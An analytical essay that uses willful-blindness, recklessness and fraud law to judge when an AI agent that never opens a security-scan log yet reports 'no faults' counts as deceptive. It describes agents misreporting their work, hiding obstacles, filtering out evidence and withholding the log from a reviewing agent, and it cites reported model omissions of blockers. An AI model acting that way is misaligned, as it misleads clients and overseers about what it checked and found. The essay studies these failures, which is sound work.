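# Willful blindness and constructive knowledge as standards for judging AI deception

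## What counts as deception, and how avoiding the truth escapes the definition

Deception means causing or sustaining a false belief in someone, on purpose or in pursuit of a goal. Most definitions require the deceiver to know, or at least think, that the belief is false, so a person who deliberately avoids finding out can mislead others without meeting the definition.

Courts have long dealt with such people by imputing knowledge to them, which means judging them as if they knew a fact, whether or not they did. Courts mainly use two doctrines to do this. Willful blindness, also called deliberate ignorance or conscious avoidance, applies to someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. Constructive knowledge applies to someone who should have known a fact because a reasonable person in their position would have discovered it.

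Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now raise the same problem. They do work for people and then report on how it went, and a system that never checked its work may still report that it went well.

### The traditional definition

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. Mahon (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, finds this too broad. Under this definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would be deceiving, and so would a person who mistakenly believes there is no philosophy talk on Friday and convinces someone else of it. Many philosophers therefore reserve "deceive" for intentional acts and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent.

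Under what Mahon calls the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief "that is known or believed to be false". The quoted words are the knowledge condition, the part of a definition of deception that states what the deceiver must know or believe about the truth of the statement. Steffi does not meet this condition, so she counts as mistaken rather than as a deceiver.

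The definition also requires success, so nobody has deceived Paul until he believes something false. Unlike lying, deception does not require a statement. A person can deceive by packing a suitcase for a holiday they do not plan to take, or by staying silent.

### An agent that does not open the log

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then usually refine them with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers or actions and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one common version, people supply the scores. In *Would AI Lie to You?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Natalie Bidnick Andreas of the University of Texas at Austin explains that if raters consistently mark some type of reply as unhelpful, the model learns to avoid it.

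An AI agent is a model with tools that let it open files, run commands and send messages over many steps without a person directing each one. Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, while working out an answer or action. This text can contain evidence of what the model treated as likely, although it may not be a complete or faithful record.

Suppose a client asks an agent to run a security scan and report the result. The scan finishes with a summary that reads only "see log", and the log records a fault. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the log records a fault. Opening the log would take two seconds, but the agent tells the client, without opening it, that the scan found no faults.

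This differs from hiding a known fact. If the agent had opened the log, read about the fault and left it out of the report, it would clearly have known about the fault. OpenAI reported a finding of this simpler kind in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two tests, its new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

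A model that finds a file missing and doesn't report it already knows about the problem. It is still unclear whether its silence gave anyone a false belief, and whether it kept silent in pursuit of a goal or merely wrote a poor report. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions. An instruction to report every known fault would not help if the agent never opened the log, because it would know of no fault to report.

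### Does a credence of 0.7 count as belief?

Actual knowledge, unlike imputed knowledge, requires the agent to hold the true belief in question. Whether the agent in the scan example does is hard to settle, because it suspects a fault but has not confirmed one, and the traditional definition does not specify how much credence a belief requires. If any credence above 0.5 is enough, the agent believes there is a fault, and the definition covers its conduct. If belief requires a credence of 0.9, the agent has no belief either way, and the definition does not cover it. Even a threshold of 0.5 would exclude an agent with a credence of 0.4, although a 40 percent chance of a security fault is far too high for an unqualified all-clear.

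Some philosophers have loosened the knowledge condition for reasons unrelated to AI. Mahon recounts a case from Bas van Fraassen in which Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is actually dangerous. If Michael has deceived her, then a deceiver need not believe that the statement is false. Thomas Carson's revised definition accordingly requires only that the deceiver "does not believe" it to be true. Seana Shiffrin similarly holds that people lie when they assert a claim without qualification while being agnostic about it.

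A case from Annette Barnes is closer to that of the unopened log. Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real one also lives, so that Evelyn will believe she is seeing a rabbit whichever of the two she sees. Evelyn sees the fake and forms a false belief, but Alyce cannot know that it is false. An agent that would send the same all-clear whatever the log contained is in much the same position as Alyce.

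Ward and colleagues brought this looser condition into AI research in 2023. Tarsney (2024) reports in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that they define deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief "that is not believed to be true", and that they formalize this definition using structural causal games, which model how agents' choices and other variables affect one another. The scan agent meets the condition because its credence in its own report is 0.3, which is not belief on any sensible threshold. If it meant the client to accept the report, it deceived the client.

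Mahon does not find the bridge case compelling, and the looser condition has two weaknesses as a way to address avoidance. First, it ignores whether the speaker could have checked, so an agent that guessed "no faults" because it lacked permission to open the log gets the same verdict as one that had 2 seconds to spare and preferred not to look. Second, it fails to catch an agent that reached the convenient belief through motivated reasoning, which means reading evidence so that it supports a conclusion already favoured. Such an agent might decide that "see log" is routine wording, reach a credence of 0.95 that all is well, and then report what it believes, in which case its failure to look would have helped it pass the test.

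The agent's report could still meet the traditional definition in one other way. The agent knows it never opened the log, yet by stating flatly that the scan found no faults, it suggests to the client that somebody has read the results, which it knows to be false. This charge is fair and may be the easiest to prove in practice, but it concerns only the basis of the report and not the fault, which is what the client cares about. It also depends on wording. "No faults have come to my attention" would be true and could mislead the client just as much.

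### Definitions that drop the knowledge condition

Other writers on AI define deception by what a system does, partly because they doubt that current systems have beliefs or intentions. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Communications of the ACM that if lying means intentionally telling an untruth to make someone believe it, an AI system cannot lie, because it has no intentions. That conclusion does little to help people who need protection from false reports.

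Tarsney gives a more practical reason. A system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He therefore calls a statement deceptive, with respect to some question, if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where she has been given all the available relevant information and has had adequate time to think. Tarsney uses what she would endorse as the standard, rather than simply what is true, because he does not want to license a system that misleads people toward beliefs its developers consider correct.

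For distance between beliefs he suggests a standard measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With only two possible answers it is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where q is the credence that the listener would endorse when fully informed and p is the one she has. Say the client starts with a credence of 0.2 that there is a fault, would endorse 0.99 after reading the log, and falls to 0.05 on hearing the all-clear. The divergence then rises from about 1.54 to about 2.91, and a statement that tends to have this effect is deceptive. The agent's own credence appears nowhere in the calculation. One adjustment is necessary, though. By "available" Tarsney means available to humanity as a whole, as on the public internet, and a client's security log is private. The definition reaches the scan only if the word also covers records that the client could open herself.

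Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a system can deceive only if it is at least able to make others believe falsehoods in the service of its own goals. Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, had earlier looked for regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs in users, where the system is optimizing for something other than truth. A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), similarly describes systems that induce false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes". The scan agent fits this family of definitions if it sent the all-clear because a reassured client lets it finish the task, and nobody has to establish what it believed about the log.

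The drawback is that honest mistakes start to look like deception. Thormann's 2026 working paper, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, raises this objection with two cases. In one, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she believes it is Tuesday when it is Monday. John laughs at her, and because she hates his mockery, she shows him the phone and convinces him that she is right. Her act moved John away from the truth and served her goal of not looking foolish, but she was honestly mistaken and did not deceive him.

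In the other case, a language model has learned from internet forums the false claim that Unicode, the standard set of computer characters, includes a seahorse emoji. The model tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum as support. Under Tarsney's definition, the answer is deceptive. It is also deceptive under Dung's if the model has the goal of pleasing users.

Thormann grants that neither Tarsney nor Dung was defining deception itself. Tarsney defined deceptive statements and Dung defined a minimal capacity for deception. Dung also agrees that where a system does have beliefs, they matter more than whether the falsehood served its goals. Tarsney could accept the seahorse verdict, since he wants stricter standards for AI than for people and the user ends up misinformed either way. That position is reasonable for a regulator choosing which outputs to restrict, but Thormann's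 objection is serious for someone who must decide whether a particular system was deceptive or merely wrong. His own remedy, though, requires the system to have something like a belief that the statement is false, which brings back the gap that may let the scan agent escape the definition.

### The ladder of mental states in criminal law

Criminal law has categories for mental states between knowing the truth and being innocently wrong. The clearest set is in the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from the American Law Institute. According to H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a casebook note, the Institute urges American legislatures to replace old words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four terms ranked from most to least culpable. Each term fits a different version of the scan.

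| Mental state | What the Code requires | The scan agent in that state |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to cause the result | Reads the log, sees the fault and reports none so that the client will believe there is none |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the circumstance exists, or practically certain that the result will follow | Reads the log and reports no faults to finish the task, practically certain that this will mislead the client |
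| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Thinks a fault quite likely, leaves the log closed and reports none |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | Never registers that "see log" could mean trouble |

For the two lower states, recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have acted. Proof of a higher state satisfies any lower one, so a person charged with recklessness cannot defend themselves by showing that they acted knowingly.

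Willful blindness ranks just below actual knowledge and above ordinary recklessness because it involves a deliberate effort not to find out. Courts that have their own tests for it treat it as knowledge. Constructive knowledge ranks with negligence because it depends on what a reasonable person would have discovered, not on what the person in question suspected. Tarsney cites a similar standard to negligence in AI research, a 2021 proposal by Evans and colleagues that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements they should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false.

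On the facts given, the scan agent was at least reckless, because it estimated a 0.7 chance of a fault and went ahead without a check that would have taken 2 seconds. Whether it also acted knowingly depends partly on a provision of the Code that doesn't mention avoidance. Where an offence requires knowledge of a fact, the provision treats awareness of "a high probability" that the fact exists as enough, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. "High" has no numerical definition in the Code, so whether 0.7 qualifies is open to argument.

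The exception matters more for an agent that has reasoned its way to a sincere belief that the log is clean. Such an agent does not know of the fault, even under this generous rule, and it is not consciously disregarding a risk, because it no longer sees one. It can only be called negligent, even though its failure to look may be what preserved the belief.

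## How courts decide that someone was willfully blind

Under the Model Penal Code's high-probability rule, the scan agent knows of the fault if a credence of 0.7 is high enough, whether or not it avoided finding out more. Most judges treat ignorance as knowledge only if the defendant also chose not to learn the truth, and they have disagreed for decades about what proves that choice.

### From naval stores to a secret compartment

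The doctrine began in England, where judges in Regina v. Sleep (1861) overturned the conviction of a man who possessed naval stores bearing the government's mark, because the jury had found neither that he knew whose goods they were nor that he "wilfully shut his eyes to the fact". Later courts took the phrase to mean that willful blindness could support a conviction.

The US Supreme Court came close to the same idea in Spurr v. United States (1899), and discussed the case again in a 2011 judgment. A federal law punished bank officers who "willfully" certified a cheque when the account lacked the money to cover it. The Court reasoned that an officer would break this law if he purposely kept himself ignorant of the balance.

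The leading American case is United States v. Jewell (1976). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided it en banc, meaning with a larger panel of judges than usual. Some encyclopedia pages wrongly attribute the decision to the Supreme Court.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld later retold the facts of Jewell's case in an opinion published alongside Kozinski's majority opinion in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). A man in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend, then offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because "it didn't sound right". Jewell accepted, although he thought there was "probably something illegal in the vehicle". He checked the glove compartment, under the front seat and the trunk, and concluded that if he could find nothing, the border officers wouldn't either. The car held 110 pounds of marijuana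 in a secret trunk compartment that Jewell had noticed but not tried to open.

The law required Jewell to have acted "knowingly". The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him even if he was not actually aware of the drugs, as long as his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning what was in the car. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. It held that people can know a fact without being certain of it, and it borrowed the Code's formula of awareness of a high probability. It also feared that if only positive knowledge counted, jurors would have to acquit a man who had deliberately kept himself ignorant.

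Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. He argued that when a statute requires knowledge, judges may not substitute another state of mind, even one they consider equally blameworthy. He also objected that the trial judge had not told the jurors that they could convict Jewell only if he was aware of a high probability of drugs, and that they must acquit him if he actually believed there were none. Without those limits, jurors could convict someone who preferred not to look but had little reason to suspect anything.

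Jewell combined the English cases' idea of shutting one's eyes to a fact with the Code's idea of awareness of a high probability that the fact exists, but one can be present without the other. Section 2.02(7) of the Code was an attempt to write willful blindness into a statute, yet its wording also covers people who did not avoid learning anything. A scan agent that lacked permission to open the log would "know" of the fault under the Code if its credence was high enough, but it would not be willfully blind, because it had no choice about whether to look.

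### The landlord who did not drive past

Most of the American cases are disputes about whether the trial judge should have given the jury a willful blindness instruction, which is the judge's explanation of the law on that subject. Judges in the Seventh Circuit, which includes Chicago, call theirs the ostrich instruction. Posner (1990) explained in *United States v. Giovanetti* when it is appropriate.

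Nicholas Janis rented a house to an acquaintance who worked as a bookmaker for a gambling ring, and the ring used it to take bets by telephone. Janis gambled with the ring himself and knew its leader. The house was on a side street, a short way from the road he took to work, so he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. He never did, and the government argued that this made him willfully blind.

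Posner disagreed. Ostriches, at least in popular belief, bury their heads so that they will not see, he wrote, so they "are not merely careless birds" that fail to follow up their suspicions. The instruction would have been proper if the house had stood on Janis's usual route and he had changed his route for fear of what he might see. Janis had shown no curiosity, but he "did nothing to prevent the truth from being communicated to him". The court sent the case back for a new trial.

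Posner was guarding against convictions for negligence. Janis was guilty only if he knew that he was assisting the gambling ring. A jury given the ostrich instruction, which explains willful blindness, might convict him because a reasonable landlord would have checked. That would be constructive knowledge, which is not enough for this crime.

Posner accepted, however, that avoidance could be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". His example was an earlier defendant who must have believed that some Scotch whisky was stolen but resolutely refused to confirm it. Posner saw no evidence that Janis had made such an effort. He did not explain how a jury could tell an effort of will from lack of interest, and in 2015 the same court criticised his formulation because it sounded like judges playing psychologist.

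### Heredia and the reason for not looking

It seems obvious that Jewell left the compartment shut so that he could deny knowledge if officers caught him. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit considered whether prosecutors must prove such a motive.

Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson when officers stopped her at a Border Patrol checkpoint and found 349.2 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, surrounded by dryer sheets. She had noticed a smell of detergent before setting off. Her aunt blamed spilled fabric softener, which Heredia did not believe. Her mother was visibly nervous and carried a lot of cash despite having no job. Heredia admitted she had suspected drugs, but testified that she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

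Kozinski, writing for the majority, required only that the person was aware of a high probability that something was true and deliberately avoided finding out. In his view, the word "deliberately" already protected people who failed to check because of coercion, an emergency or the lack of any meaningful choice. He considered any other reason for not checking irrelevant because it did not affect whether the person had enough information to count as knowing.

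Kleinfeld agreed that the conviction should stand but wanted a third element, a motive to avoid criminal responsibility. Without it, he argued, the law would impose a duty to investigate other people. A man who puts his mother's suitcase in the car would have to search it if she was "a child of the sixties". He added that FedEx surely carries drugs sometimes, and that it leaves packages closed to save time and money, not to escape prosecution. Kozinski replied that FedEx has no reason to think any particular package probably contains drugs. If a package leaked white powder and the carrier did not investigate, he was willing to hold the carrier liable.

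The FedEx reply is sound, but Kozinski's main argument against the motive requirement would also rule out the avoidance requirement, which he kept. Like motive, avoidance has no bearing on how much information a person has. If avoidance matters because it shows something about the person's choice, the reason for that choice would seem to matter too. At the time, the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits had adopted the motive requirement.

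Judge Susan Graber and three colleagues would have overruled Jewell. She pointed out that Congress could have written "having reasonable cause to believe", as it had elsewhere in the same drug statute. She also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because jurors need no special instruction to infer that a drug courier knew about the drugs. Similarly, if a husband regularly comes home at one in the morning with lipstick on his shirts, his wife's friends will say that she knows about the affair, even if she refuses to confirm it.

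Kozinski's two elements remain the law in the Ninth Circuit. The circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model instruction for trial judges, includes both elements and does not require a motive. It bars a finding of knowledge if the defendant actually believed that there were no drugs, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

The Ninth Circuit has also interpreted avoidance more broadly than Posner did. In an unpublished 2016 ruling, which does not bind later courts, it considered the case of a man named Galvez-Machado. Strangers had offered him $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat, and he had ridden in a van for hours to a deserted beach at midnight. The judges held that a jury could treat his failure to inquire in those circumstances as deliberate ignorance, even though he had taken no active steps to avoid learning the truth.

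### The copied fryer

The Supreme Court set out its own test in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011). SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool during cooking, and patented it in the US in 1991. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. That fryer had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market.

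Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell its design, but did not tell him that the design was a copy. He did not find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam that month. SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about an earlier lawsuit.

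The Court first held that a company induces infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe a patent. It then held, by eight votes to one, that willful blindness satisfies this requirement. Justice Samuel Alito noted that the federal appeals courts worded the doctrine differently but, with the possible exception of the court for the District of Columbia, all accepted it. He drew two requirements from their decisions:

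1. The defendant must actually believe, and not merely have reason to believe, that a fact is highly probable.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

A person who meets both requirements "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts". Alito contrasted this person with defendants who are merely reckless or negligent. The lower court had found against Pentalpha because it "deliberately disregarded a known risk" of a patent. Alito rejected that test because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent to a risk without actively trying to avoid the truth.

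Pentalpha still lost, because the Court found enough evidence to meet the stricter test. Pentalpha had researched the market and knew that SEB's fryer was selling well. It thought the technology was valuable enough to copy. Its president, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. The jury could infer from these facts that Pentalpha thought a patent was highly likely.

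The Court inferred deliberate avoidance from the choice of an overseas model and, above all, from Sham's decision not to tell the lawyer about the copying. Alito could think of no motive for withholding this except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". When a questioner asked Sham whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, he answered only that a patent search is not an "easy job". Motive was Alito's best evidence that the avoidance was deliberate, though it is not one of his two requirements.

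This reasoning also blurs the line between acting and failing to act. Pentalpha's most telling "action" was to commission an inquiry and stay silent about the fact most likely to make it succeed, which went beyond a lack of curiosity. It could then point to the lawyer's letter as evidence of care. An AI agent could do something similar by asking a second agent to review the scan summary without mentioning the log.

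Kennedy, by now on the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, repeating his position from Jewell that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He doubted that a willfully blind defendant is always as culpable as a knowing one, and thought legislatures should decide that moral question. He also read Spurr more narrowly, arguing that the 1899 Court had let jurors infer a bad purpose from deliberate ignorance but had not let ignorance replace knowledge. He objected that the majority, in a civil case, seemed to be approving the doctrine for all federal crimes without hearing from criminal defence lawyers.

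One of his weaker objections was that a person can think it highly probable that a product might infringe and still conclude that it does not. It is hard to hold both views about a single fact at the same time, since an agent with a credence of 0.7 that the log records a fault cannot also believe that it records none. His better point was that the doctrine may be unnecessary. The law often treats a well-founded judgment of probability as knowledge, so a jury might have found that Pentalpha simply knew. He would have returned the case to the lower court to examine the trial record, which was over 1,000 pages long.

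### Cases since Global-Tech

Several appeals courts have since applied the Global-Tech test in criminal cases. Two Supreme Court decisions from 2026 address related issues, but neither appears to have changed the test.

The more prominent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years, a monitoring company working for the music industry sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices linking its subscribers to copyright infringement. In that period, Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that knowing some customers will infringe does not make a provider liable for contributing to their infringement. The provider must have intended them to use the service that way,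 which means that it either encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard under which knowledge and a material contribution were enough for liability. The decision therefore makes willful blindness less useful to copyright owners without redefining it. If actual knowledge does not make a provider liable, imputed knowledge cannot either. In the 2003 Aimster case, for example, the Seventh Circuit held a file-sharing service willfully blind because its design prevented it from seeing what users exchanged, but that finding alone would no longer be enough. Similarly, in judging deception, proof that an agent knew of a fault would not prove that it meant the client to believe there was none.

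The other decision, Hikma v. Amarin, concerned induced patent infringement, as Global-Tech did. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hikma Pharmaceuticals v. Amarin Pharma* still lists knowledge of infringement as an element of the claim and explains that the Court ruled only on a different element, the "active steps" a company must take to encourage infringement. The Court also quoted Global-Tech, as the notes to Haug Partners' *Navigating Induced Infringement* show.

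*United States v. Carrie Musselman* (LAW.co, 2026), a Seventh Circuit judgment from August 2026, did more to develop the idea of avoidance. It concerned a chiropractor whose practice overcharged Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people. Among other overcharges, the practice billed a stick-on pain device as a surgical implant. The device cost her $500 or less and brought in $6,500 on average. Six employees questioned the billing code. Musselman asked the manufacturer, who referred her to a consultant who did work for his company. The consultant told her the code was correct.

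Musselman argued that someone who asks questions cannot be willfully blind. Judge Nancy Maldonado answered that defendants cannot protect themselves by taking steps that are "obviously not going to produce real answers". A consulting firm had warned Musselman not to trust vendors about billing codes, and an article from an employee contained the same warning. She could have called Medicare or a coding expert with nothing to gain from the answer. Choosing an obviously unreliable source when better ones were available went beyond recklessness.

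The court also held that failing to ask "natural and obvious questions" can count as avoidance, especially for someone with heightened duties, such as a business owner who oversees billing. This departs somewhat from Posner's landlord example. Yet the trial judge had told the jurors not to convict Musselman if she merely "failed to make an effort to discover the truth". The two positions are consistent only if failing to ask is evidence that a person decided not to know, but not enough by itself to convict. The trial judge called his decision to give the instruction "a close call", and the appeals court deferred to him.

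### England and Canada

English law calls the doctrine blind-eye knowledge, after Admiral Nelson, who supposedly put a telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing a signal. The main modern authority is Manifest Shipping v. Uni-Polaris (2001), an insurance case about a ship called the Star Sea. An engine-room fire had wrecked the ship, partly because the captain did not know how to use its carbon dioxide system properly. The insurers did not have to pay if the owners had sent the ship to sea knowing it was unfit. They argued that the owners had turned a blind eye, since fires had already damaged other ships in the fleet.

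The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled for the owners. Lord Scott required a firmly grounded suspicion about specific facts and a deliberate decision to avoid confirming them. The owners may have been badly negligent in not checking what the captain knew, but they had not refused to look into a suspicion that he was ignorant. Lord Scott did not require an outward act, but he did require a conscious reason for not looking, so laziness would not be enough.

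Canadian courts also focus on the decision not to ask. In Sansregret v. The Queen (1985), a man broke into his former partner's home and threatened her. She pretended that they might reconcile and submitted to sex out of fear. He knew that she had complained to the police of rape after a similar incident a few weeks earlier. The trial judge found that he honestly believed she consented, and acquitted him of rape. An appeal court overturned the acquittal and convicted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction. It held that a person is willfully blind if he realises he needs to inquire but chooses not to because he would rather not know the truth. It also held that a belief he preserves in this way is no defence.

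R. v. Briscoe (2010) applied the same test to a man who drove a group to a golf course where others raped and killed a 13-year-old girl. He later told police he had not wanted to see or know what they were going to do. The trial judge acquitted him for lack of knowledge, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for a new trial because the judge had not considered willful blindness. The Court emphasised that a person is willfully blind only if they suspect enough to see the need for further inquiry and deliberately choose not to make it, which is more than carelessness.

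### Applying the tests to the unopened log

These courts differ mainly on how strong the suspicion must be, whether avoidance requires an act, and whether the reason for the avoidance matters. The outcome of the scan agent's case can depend on any of these.

**Strength of suspicion.** American courts usually require belief in a high probability, although some have spoken of "strong suspicion". No court has put a number on either phrase. A credence of 0.7 that the log records a fault plausibly meets the American standard, but 0.4 does not. The Canadian test could find an agent willfully blind at 0.4, because that is enough for the agent to see the need to check. Under the English test, the source of the suspicion also matters. The agent's suspicion is specific because the words "see log" direct it to a particular record of this scan. A general sense that scans often miss things would not qualify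 at any credence.

**Act or failure to ask.** An agent that leaves the log closed resembles Janis, who did not drive past his house. An agent that sets a filter to keep the log's contents from ever reaching it resembles a landlord who changes his route to avoid the house, and every court discussed here would call that avoidance. An agent that asks a second agent to check the summary but conceals the log's existence, as Pentalpha concealed the copying, falls between the two. That would probably satisfy Global-Tech. It is doubtful that simply not opening a file would, because Alito demanded "active efforts". The client would have a stronger case under Musselman, because it hired the agent to run the scan and report the result. Reading the result was therefore arguably the agent's duty, and what the log contained was the natural and obvious question.

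**Motive.** If the agent leaves the log closed only to finish sooner, it could still count as knowing under Kozinski's rule, provided it considered opening the log and decided against it. Kleinfeld would excuse it, as he would excuse FedEx. If the agent leaves the log closed because it would have to report a confirmed fault, it also meets Kleinfeld's requirement, as long as avoiding an unwelcome report is treated like avoiding prosecution.

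The table gives the likely verdict on an agent with a credence of 0.7, assuming that this counts as a high probability.

| Test | Leaves the log closed to save time | Leaves it closed to avoid having to report a fault | Filters out the log for the same reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Kozinski in Heredia | Knows, if it chose not to look | Knows | Knows |
| Kleinfeld in Heredia | Does not know | Knows | Knows |
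| Posner in Giovanetti | Does not know | Possibly, as mental avoidance | Knows |
| Global-Tech | Probably does not know | Doubtful without an act | Knows |
| Musselman | Possibly, given its duty to report | Probably knows | Knows |
| English law | Does not know | Knows | Knows |
| Canadian law | Does not know | Knows | Knows |

An agent might instead use motivated reasoning about the words "see log" to reach a sincere credence of 0.95 that the scan was clean. The Ninth Circuit's instruction and the Model Penal Code would both excuse that agent. The Global-Tech test would not cover the agent either, unless it had earlier strongly suspected a fault and avoided the log at that point. Canadian law is the strictest. Under Sansregret, the agent's honest belief would not help it if it had once seen the need to open the log and had declined because it preferred not to know.

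## Lower standards: constructive knowledge, recklessness and rules that ignore knowledge

Most of the willful blindness cases concern conduct, such as carrying drugs or copying a fryer. An AI system accused of deception has usually made a false statement, and the law of false statements has its own rules about what a speaker must know. The scan agent would be responsible under several of these rules without proof that it avoided the log, and under some even if it had suspected nothing.

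### Fraud without knowledge

The leading English case on fraud is *Derry v Peek* (1889), decided by the House of Lords. A tramway company stated in its prospectus that a special Act of Parliament gave it the right to use steam power instead of horses. But the company also needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which later refused it. Henry Peek, who had bought shares because of the prospectus, sued the directors for deceit.

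The directors testified that they had expected the Board to consent as a matter of course, since it had already seen their plans. The trial judge believed them, but the Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief. The House of Lords reversed that decision. Lord Herschell said a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, "without belief in its truth", or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He regarded recklessness as one way of lacking belief, because a person who does not care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it.

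An honest belief is therefore a defence, and the lack of one is enough for fraud even if the speaker does not know the truth. This is close to the looser knowledge condition that Carson and Ward later proposed. Herschell reasoned that anyone who makes a statement for others to act on also vouches for believing it, so a speaker who lacks that belief misrepresents their own state of mind.

"Recklessly" has a different meaning in Herschell's definition of fraud from the one in the Model Penal Code. Under the Code, people can be reckless even if they believe there is probably no problem. An agent with a credence of 0.7 that a scan was clean might believe its all-clear and still be taking a 30 percent risk of being wrong. The scan agent is in a worse position because its credence in its own report is only 0.3. If it meant the client to rely on the report, and the client did so and suffered a loss,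 it committed fraud in Herschell's sense. The client would not have to prove that the agent did anything to avoid the log.

An agent without permission to open the log would get the same verdict. This is less unfair than it seems, because the agent could have told the client it had not seen the results.

### Careless beliefs and purposeful avoidance

Herschell was much more lenient towards people who believe what they say for bad reasons. He thought someone who forms a belief carelessly, or is "unreasonably credulous", may deserve blame but is not a fraud. In an 1867 case, Lord Chelmsford had suggested that a statement could amount to deceit if it rested on a belief "which the least inquiry would immediately correct". A belief that two seconds with the log would have changed fits that description. Herschell thought Chelmsford had confused evidence of fraud with fraud itself. Weak grounds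 may convince a court that the speaker never held the belief, but they do not make a sincere speaker fraudulent.

The directors' account was plausible under this test. A General Hutchinson had made the same mistake in a report to the Board of Trade itself, although he obviously knew what the special Act said.

Herschell added the qualification that he would hold honest belief absent if he thought a speaker "had shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely abstained from inquiring". This could decide the case of an agent that suspects a fault, deliberately leaves the log closed, and then reasons its way to a credence of 0.95 that the scan was clean. Herschell may have meant that avoidance is strong evidence against a claimed belief. Proof that the credence really was 0.95 would then clear the agent. Or he may have meant that a belief preserved by avoidance is not honest, however firm it is, which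 would bring English fraud law close to the Canadian rule in Sansregret. The first reading fits the rest of his judgment better, because he insists throughout that evidence of fraud is distinct from fraud itself.

### Negligent misrepresentation

Herschell reached his conclusion "with some reluctance". He saw a good case for making companies legally responsible for careless statements in a prospectus, but thought only Parliament should do it. Parliament responded with the Directors Liability Act 1890, and the decision is still good law, according to LawTeacher's case summary *Derry v Peek*, updated in March 2026.

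Courts later developed a separate wrong, negligent misrepresentation, for honest speakers who take too little care. In Hedley Byrne v. Heller (1963), the House of Lords accepted that a person who gives information can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on their skill, even without a contract between them. In the United States, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, describes a similar liability for people who supply false information to guide others in business and fail to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it. England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 goes further. If a false statement persuades someone to enter a contract with the speaker, the speaker must prove that they had reasonable grounds for believing it.

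The scan agent would probably be negligent whatever it believed, because the client relied on it to report the results and reading them would have taken two seconds. But negligence would not make the report deceitful, and courts treat the two wrongs differently. In England, a person liable for deceit generally pays for all the loss that flows directly from it, while a negligent person generally pays only for foreseeable loss.

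### Three ways to act "knowingly"

In the US False Claims Act, "knowingly" covers people who would be considered reckless under other laws. Congress passed the Act in 1863 because contractors were defrauding the government during the Civil War. It imposes penalties and triple damages on those who knowingly submit false claims for government money. Under the definition in the U.S. Code (2010), a person acts knowingly if they have actual knowledge that the information is false, or act in "deliberate ignorance" or "reckless disregard" of whether it is true. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

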